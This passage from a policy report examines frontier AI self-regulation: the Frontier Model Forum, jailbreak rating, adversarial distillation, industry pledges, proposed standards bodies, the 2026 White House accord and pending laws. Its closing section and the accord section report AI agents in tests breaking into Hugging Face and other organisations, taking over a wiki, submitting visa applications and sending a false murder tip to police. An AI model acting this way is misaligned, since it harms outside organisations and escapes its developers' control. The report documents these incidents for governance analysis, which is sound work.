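The forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which supports research with $12 million contributed by the four founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The forum then took over, so a body that the developers control now awards grants for research into the dangers of their own models.

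Most of the forum's output is written advice. The newest example, released in November 2026, is a framework for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the framework to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Under the system described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A company could use the scores to fix its worst jailbreaks first. The forum is taking public comments until December 21, much as the SEC does on FINRA's rules, but no company will have to use the framework.

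### What members share

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the forum defines in *FMF Information Sharing*. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threat information covers attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including clues to who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon.

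If Microsoft found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, for example, it could send the details to the other five members, which could test their own models and block the technique. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as evaluating models or improving safeguards.

The forum described the first year's results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. In May, the forum wrote in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member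 firms".

The forum did not describe any of these improvements or say how many items its members shared, in total or individually, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six contribute or some mostly receive. A company benefits from its rivals' warnings even if it sends none, so some members may well be sharing less than they could.

The founders gave the forum a mandate to share information with governments and other interested groups as well, but so far only the six members receive the information covered by the agreement. The forum plans to test sharing it with other frontier developers and is considering how to share it with governments. Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the American government.

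Uncertainty about competition law limits cooperation between frontier developers, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, and American competition agencies often take months to give formal advice. A competition lawsuit helped to close the advertisers' alliance in 2024. The forum built legal and technical safeguards into its agreement to reduce this risk.

### Copying members' models

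In April 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Bloomberg Law ran the story as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), and The Star ran it as *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

The copying works through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model usually breaks the rival's terms of service, and the forum calls this adversarial distillation.

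*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which could pass for an ordinary business customer's use. Such fraud is easier to spot if several companies share what they find, and the Frontier Model Forum is a sensible place to do that.

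The safety argument is that the student model learns the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the forum gives the example of coding skills that could help with cyberattacks. The danger is greatest if the copier releases its model for anyone to download. Members of Congress have also treated such copying as a security issue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it in April, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank.

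The companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials estimate that distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that this copying could weaken the commercial incentive to invest in frontier models.

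Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much distillation adds to the danger. Of the three Chinese developers that Anthropic named, MiniMax had 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot had 3.4 million, and DeepSeek had only 150,000. Yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. He wants a government study before any strict new law, because a law that made a model's answers its developer's property could protect the big companies from legitimate competition. But he supports letting the companies share information about fraudulent accounts.

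Blocking a fraudulent account serves both safety and commercial purposes, but the commercial benefit is more certain, because a copied model can take customers even if it is harmless. That benefit is no reason for companies to stop sharing information. The studies of Responsible Care suggest that industry programmes work best where better conduct is already profitable. The forum would face a harder test if a warning required a member to delay a profitable release.

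The dispute also strains the forum's policy against lobbying. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that he would not advocate specific policies. But in the same testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he advised lawmakers to strengthen existing information channels, including the forum's, instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law and wrote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". His advice may be sound, but it favours the forum and its members.

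### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the month the forum began, seven companies, including the forum's four founders, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, and do research on risks to society and on problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no way to check whether companies were keeping them.

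At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining when a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included Elon Musk's company xAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. The Frontier Model Forum has since published technical reports on how to put such frameworks into practice.

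### Whether the companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledges. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company limits which staff can access its model weights, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each test. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

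The average company met 53% of the tests. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 showed no evidence of meeting that commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

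The forum probably did little to raise its members' scores above those of other companies. Companies earned one of the study's 30 points largely by being members, but this explains only about three percentage points of the 34-point gap. More importantly, the forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, and the study scored only what companies had published. Some of the lower scorers also develop few models of their own, so commitments such as protecting model weights apply poorly to them. Unlike Responsible Care, which drew in the heavier polluters, the forum has entry conditions that favour companies that already look careful.

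A company may also score low because it disclosed little, even if it kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has some reason to keep its security measures secret. Disclosure has since become less reliable as evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers' openness each year, found that developers had become less open, reversing earlier progress.

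The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, judges companies more broadly. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including the Seoul commitments, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows the results beside the White House scores; the index's scores, out of 4.3, are in brackets.

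| Company | In the forum? | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google | Yes | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | Did not sign | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
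| xAI | No | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

Forum members did better again, but none got a B. On plans for preventing a catastrophe that threatens humanity, no company got higher than a D+. Z.ai had still not published a safety framework, two years after it promised one in Seoul.

The index's most important finding for the forum is that all four of the members it graded had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Each company has a reason to do this, since one that stops alone would fall behind its rivals. But a promise to stop if others stop is useful only if somebody can verify that they have, which the forum does not do. Its entry conditions require only a review process that could delay or suspend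 a release, so a company can abandon a pledge to pause and still qualify.

The Institute is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, an issue the Institute has campaigned on, and another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Some of the experts are campaigners, and they all chose their own weights for the indicators. Another panel might have given different grades, but the retreat from the pause pledges doesn't depend on how the indicators are weighted.

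### Developers outside the forum

The five lowest-ranked companies in the index are outside the forum, as are Moonshot and MiniMax, the two Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of the most copying. The forum is unlikely to invite companies that its members accuse of fraud, and some of the others could not meet its entry conditions. For example, the Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

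The forum still has some influence on outsiders. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the forum's advice, such as its protocols for testing models. But xAI is free to ignore that advice, and its framework earned only a D in the index.

Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO. The Frontier Model Forum's members have no power over companies outside it, such as xAI and DeepSeek, but a serious accident at one of those companies could turn lawmakers against the members too.

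### Sharing knowledge or policing

The forum says its founders built it to share knowledge, in response to the complaint that it polices nobody. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that companies will speak frankly about their weaknesses only if they do not fear that doing so will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help competitors. The forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the reports of serious incidents that a law might require companies to send to a regulator.

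The AICPA's trouble keeping its investigation files confidential supports this argument. But INPO kept its grades within the industry and still made chief executives answer for them. The need for frankness is a good reason for the forum not to report its members to the government, but it doesn't explain why members never check one another.

Measured against the five jobs of a regulator, the forum does only parts of three.

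| Job | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Binding rules that the SEC approves | Advice that members may ignore |
| Admitting members | Brokers must join and pass its checks | Developers may apply if they meet its conditions |
| Checking members | Regular examinations | No inspections |
| Punishing members | Fines, suspensions and bans | No penalties |
| Collecting confidential information | Firms must open their books | Members decide what to share |

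The forum is therefore not a self-regulator. Calling it one would mislead people into blaming it for failures it has no power to prevent. It could also weaken support for regulation, as modest environmental programmes did in experiments, by persuading lawmakers that an industry body is checking these companies, when each company mostly checks itself.

If a scandal led to a new statutory regulator, it could take over little from the Frontier Model Forum, which has no inspectors, disciplinary records or binding rules. Some members seem to accept that enforcement needs a different body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a separate standards authority modelled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

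## The 2026 plans for an AI standards body, and the White House accord

In April 2026, a government-supervised self-regulator for frontier AI was one writer's proposal. By July, the Treasury Secretary was backing a version of it. By the end of September, that version had stalled, three developers were planning their own body without a government supervisor, and six companies had signed a short voluntary accord with President Trump.

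### From April to the stalled order

In Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, Mark Thomas proposed a body like FINRA that every frontier developer would have to join and the federal government would supervise.

In early June Trump signed an executive order that set up a much lighter arrangement. Developers may voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day review window, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Trump had revoked President Biden's mandatory scheme on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

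Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation that month. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called the new body a FARO. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI also wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic suggested defining a frontier developer partly by the firm's finances. A financial test is easy to apply, but it could miss a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue.

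Two government interventions that summer gave developers a reason to want fixed rules. Anthropic had to switch off its new model, Fable 5, after the Commerce Department placed it under export controls. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. He thinks neither the developers nor the government was happy with this way of working.

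On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body that would test the strongest models before release. He wanted it running before the end of the year. The labs would pay for it, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Such a body might make the companies' pledges to pause more credible, because a promise to stop if rivals stop means little until somebody can check that they have.

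Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator for frontier AI, also modeled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

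On July 23, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon converge on an AI regulator. They argued that its success would depend on design choices officials and companies were then making. But the administration never settled on a design. According to Stan, a draft executive order on federal oversight failed to win enough support within the administration, and the plan stalled.

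### What supervision would involve

Thomas's July article sets out the most detailed design. The body's rules would bind every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. Companies would have to put a new model through a set of safety tests before releasing it or using it internally. The body's examiners would also audit how the company chose its data, trained the model and monitored it after release. If the company disputed a finding, the two sides would first look for a remedy. Only the disputes that proved hardest to resolve would go to a formal hearing, with appeals to the body's board, the supervising agency and a federal court.

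The supervisor would be a new agency, built from CAISI's testing staff and kept in the Commerce Department. Every rule would need its approval, and it would keep the power to impose the heaviest penalties, such as large fines or the suspension of a model already on the market. It could also ask the body for a rule by a set date and write its own if the result was inadequate. Thomas expects that a body without this threat would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a self-regulator likewise does little enforcement unless the government might act.

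Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and member firms would elect the industry governors instead of each holding a seat. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but his rule comes close to giving the industry a veto over its overseers. On a board with 12 independent and ten industry governors, five industry governors voting together could block any independent candidate they thought too strict.

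Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum's entire 2025 revenue would have paid three of them for a year. He would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. To take invented figures, if the body needed 200 such engineers and compute sales came to $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would cover their pay. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power as well as developing models, so they would still pay a good deal of the levy, but no developer could cut off the money the way the American audit firms did in 2000.

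Each developer would also name safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off evaluations. Officers could lose the licence for signing carelessly, and could keep it for their next job if they left an employer after a dispute.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them. If a model's weights were free to download, the duty to comply would fall on the American companies that deployed it. Those companies could use only models on an official register and would have to declare that they had not weakened the models' safeguards. Thomas admits that this would work better on businesses than on determined individuals.

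He also concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding, high pay and quick procedures, but says it never has. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, comes close to being a counterexample. Company fees fund it and its staff are not civil servants, so it has many of the practical advantages Thomas wants, without industry-elected seats.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would prefer an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft design before airlines can fly it and can ground the aircraft later. Manufacturers have no votes on a board overseeing the agency, but it lets their employees do much of the checking. A state agency would therefore not end the dependence on industry expertise that leads people to propose self-regulation.

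### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later and said the idea came from Hassabis.

On September 24 The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without the government oversight they had first wanted. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to later reports, which Stan summarises, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief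 executive. They had not set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and by early December there was no public sign of a launch.

The missing detail is whether the body could fine or expel members. If it could, it would be an ordinary self-regulator. Otherwise, it would be an industry forum with more ambitious standards than the Frontier Model Forum's. Either way, no agency would approve its rules or hear appeals, as one does for FINRA's members and customers.

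Competition law is a more immediate difficulty. Thomas thinks Congress must create an exception for coordination on safety, to give the body protection like FINRA's. The advertisers' alliance, which X sued, had no such protection. An agreement among three leading developers to delay their products, as Hassabis's slowdown might require, would be more likely to attract a lawsuit than a list of harmful content. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that meet the resulting standards. This plan would need support from the White House, where the draft order had just failed.

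Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but says "the dispute is over who writes them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere has a commercial reason to object to rules that its larger rivals write. Its objection still deserves attention, because a firm not involved in writing the rules is the most likely to notice one that mainly raises newcomers' costs.

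### The accord of September 29

In the weeks before the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests that were supposed to be controlled. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17–20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

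Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated a draft before a White House lunch. The idea grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, helped gather support. The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) takes this account from Semafor and Politico, both of which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

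The text runs to fewer than 400 words. The companies promised four layers of protection:

- technical controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and against models hacking other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to monitor those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work;
- a committee of the company's board to review the reports from both.

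Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The accord therefore covers four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. It also covers xAI, a developer outside the forum, but no Chinese developers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the safety failures.

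David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it struck a reasonable balance between regulation and room to innovate, including in safety research (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

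Others focused on who would enforce the accord. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke its word, though he told AFP that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation were growing (quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026)). At the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. American audit firms did assess each other under peer review, but under the accord each company hires its own assessor.

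### The task force and its deadlines

Trump first talked about a board of about ten people to watch over the industry. He then named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action.

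The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period, which ends on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

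On December 3 the White House published dates for the accord's promises, which are still voluntary. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

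Companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards the auditors will check are due, and each company can write its own standards. Nobody certifies the auditors either. The Standards Authority might take on that job, among others, but the auditors will probably be at work before it opens, and it would be a body of AI developers approving the people who audit AI developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asked who audits the auditors. The problem is real, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and stands to gain if accreditation becomes compulsory.

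### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some outsiders access on terms the companies set themselves. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

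OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

A company with even a narrow right to redact can withhold a lot. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. No law requires either company to keep its assessors.

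### Laws already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. In November New York began registering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register by January 1, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

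These laws mostly compel disclosure. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and published on November 18 recommends that California gain the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors by themselves. It also recommends independent monitors inside the labs. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on this from January.

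The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market and fine the developer for refusing.

The American government can sometimes stop a model too, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 through export controls. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers. When an agency uses them as a safety rule, developers have no published standard to meet.

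### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. By early December there were three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

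- **FRONTIER Act:** Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. Obernolte co-led the original version but has not formally joined this one.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and it would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models improve.

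Hashim and colleagues, who openly favour strong regulation, call the SAFE AI Act the best of the three but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, most of it would not take effect until July 2028.

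### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who it covers | Who pays | Board | Supervisor | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's July design | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | A levy on sellers of computing power | Independent majority | A new agency built from CAISI | Yes, if a model fails its tests; the supervisor could also suspend a released model |
| Hassabis's body | Frontier developers, with rules for foreign models | Mostly the industry | Eminent scientists | The federal government | It would test models first and could coordinate a slowdown |
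| Treasury-backed plan | Frontier developers; details not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The SEC | Not reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not announced | Not announced | None | Not announced |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Each company hires its own auditor | A committee of each company's own board | A White House task force without legal penalties | No |

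The accord and the Standards Authority are the furthest along but have the least power. Because companies can start both without Congress, they are quick to set up, but a developer could also leave either one when it had a profitable model to release. Thomas's body could hold that developer back only after Congress had passed a statute.

Delay also suits some of the people who would have to agree to a statute. A developer that expects to be ahead next year loses more from a binding test than from a voluntary audit, and the administration has promised not to "stifle" the technology. But the companies asked for federal oversight before they dropped it from their plan, so the White House was at least part of the obstacle in 2026. A new Congress, California's proposals or an incident worse than the visa applications could lead the administration to reconsider before the task force finishes in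 February.

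## Warning signs, and which of them frontier AI bodies show

Congress has not decided who should regulate frontier AI, and it may not decide until there is a scandal. Five of the eight scandals in the case histories ended with the state taking over from a self-regulator.

### Eight scandals on ten conditions

For the nuclear operators, the table covers Peach Bottom rather than Three Mile Island, because the Three Mile Island accident happened before INPO existed. It leaves out the advertisers' alliance, which closed because of a lawsuit.

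| Condition | Auditors (US) | City of London | LIBOR | Estate agents (BC) | Football (England) | Stockbrokers (US) | Nuclear operators (US) | Newspapers (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the state take over?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Could the body punish a large member severely? | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
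| Was its money safe from its members? | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Were all the major firms inside? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did outsiders expose the failure? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the body or its members hide failures? | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a second scandal? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
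| Did the victims organise? | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Did a state agency already oversee the firms? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could public authorities already deal with the misconduct? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the government back a statutory regulator? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Most of the features that critics blamed for the five takeovers also appear in the three other cases. Outsiders exposed the failure nearly every time. Someone hid failures in at least three of the takeovers and in all three other cases, and there was a second scandal in three of the takeovers and two of the other cases. These features are signs that a self-regulator is in trouble, but they are little help in predicting what a government will do.

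Funding and penalties seem to matter more for whether a particular body survives. Stockbrokers could not trade without joining the NASD, and utilities that left INPO risked losing their insurance. Both bodies survived. Newspaper publishers were free to leave the Press Complaints Commission, which collapsed, but they replaced it with another body of their own. Secure funding did not save British Columbia's Real Estate Council, though.

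Only the last two rows separate the groups cleanly. Government support for a statutory regulator is close to being the outcome itself, so it is useful as a warning sign only if it is visible early. It can also change fast. In 2000 the auditors' overseers thought Congress was unlikely to act, but it did in 2002.

The cases also divide by whether public authorities could already deal with the misconduct. The SEC could censure the NASD and write its own rule on dealers' quotes, the NRC could shut Peach Bottom, and phone hacking was a crime, though the police had neglected it. But in British Columbia the resales were legal, and nobody outside football could remove a club's owner. This difference probably matters because creating a regulator takes money and legislative time, which a government can save if it can punish the offenders under existing law.

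The three "partly" answers in that row are judgement calls. For example, the FSA could fine Barclays but had no say over how the bankers' association ran LIBOR, and anyone who thinks the fine was enough would find a weaker pattern. Eight cases is also a very small sample. If all ten conditions were coin tosses unrelated to the outcome, there would still be about an even chance that at least one of them matched the outcome, or its opposite, in seven or more of the eight cases.

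### Signs that somebody could check beforehand

Concealment and official resolve are easy to recognise years later, but they are useful as warnings only if an observer can test for them before knowing the outcome.

| Sign | What would count as seeing it |
|---|---|
| Members can refuse an inquiry | A firm withholds documents or money from an investigator and suffers no penalty |
| Outsiders expose failures first | A victim, journalist or researcher reveals a failure before the firm responsible does |
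| Victims hear late | A firm that knows of a failure takes more than 72 hours to tell the people affected |
| Old failures pile up | An inquiry into one case finds many earlier ones |
| Reform does not hold | The same kind of failure happens again after the firm says it has fixed the cause |
| Insiders warn in public | Staff resign and accuse their employer or industry of endangering others |
| Victims organise | People or institutions that the firms have harmed campaign together for a regulator |
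| Existing law falls short | A court or agency finds that it cannot punish the conduct |
| Leading firms want a regulator | A large firm backs a particular bill under which the state could punish it |
| A government commits itself | A governing party promises a regulator at an election or introduces a bill to create one |

The 72-hour figure comes from New York's new law on reporting AI incidents to the state. Victims have at least as strong a claim to be told promptly. The first seven signs show that self-regulation is failing or under pressure, while the last three relate more directly to a state regulator taking over.

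### Agents that acted without authorisation

In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems or contacted them without permission. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and it reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack during a test.

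Most of the dates below come from Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

| Company | What its agents did | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | July | Staff missed signs from late May | July 21 |
| OpenAI | Took over a German-language wiki | From May | Accounts differ | Early September |
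| OpenAI | Entered an Australian health statistics portal | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Not given | After reviewing over 141,000 test runs | July 30 |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Not given | Not given | August 5 |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | Not given | September 18, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | July 18 | Not given | October 9 |

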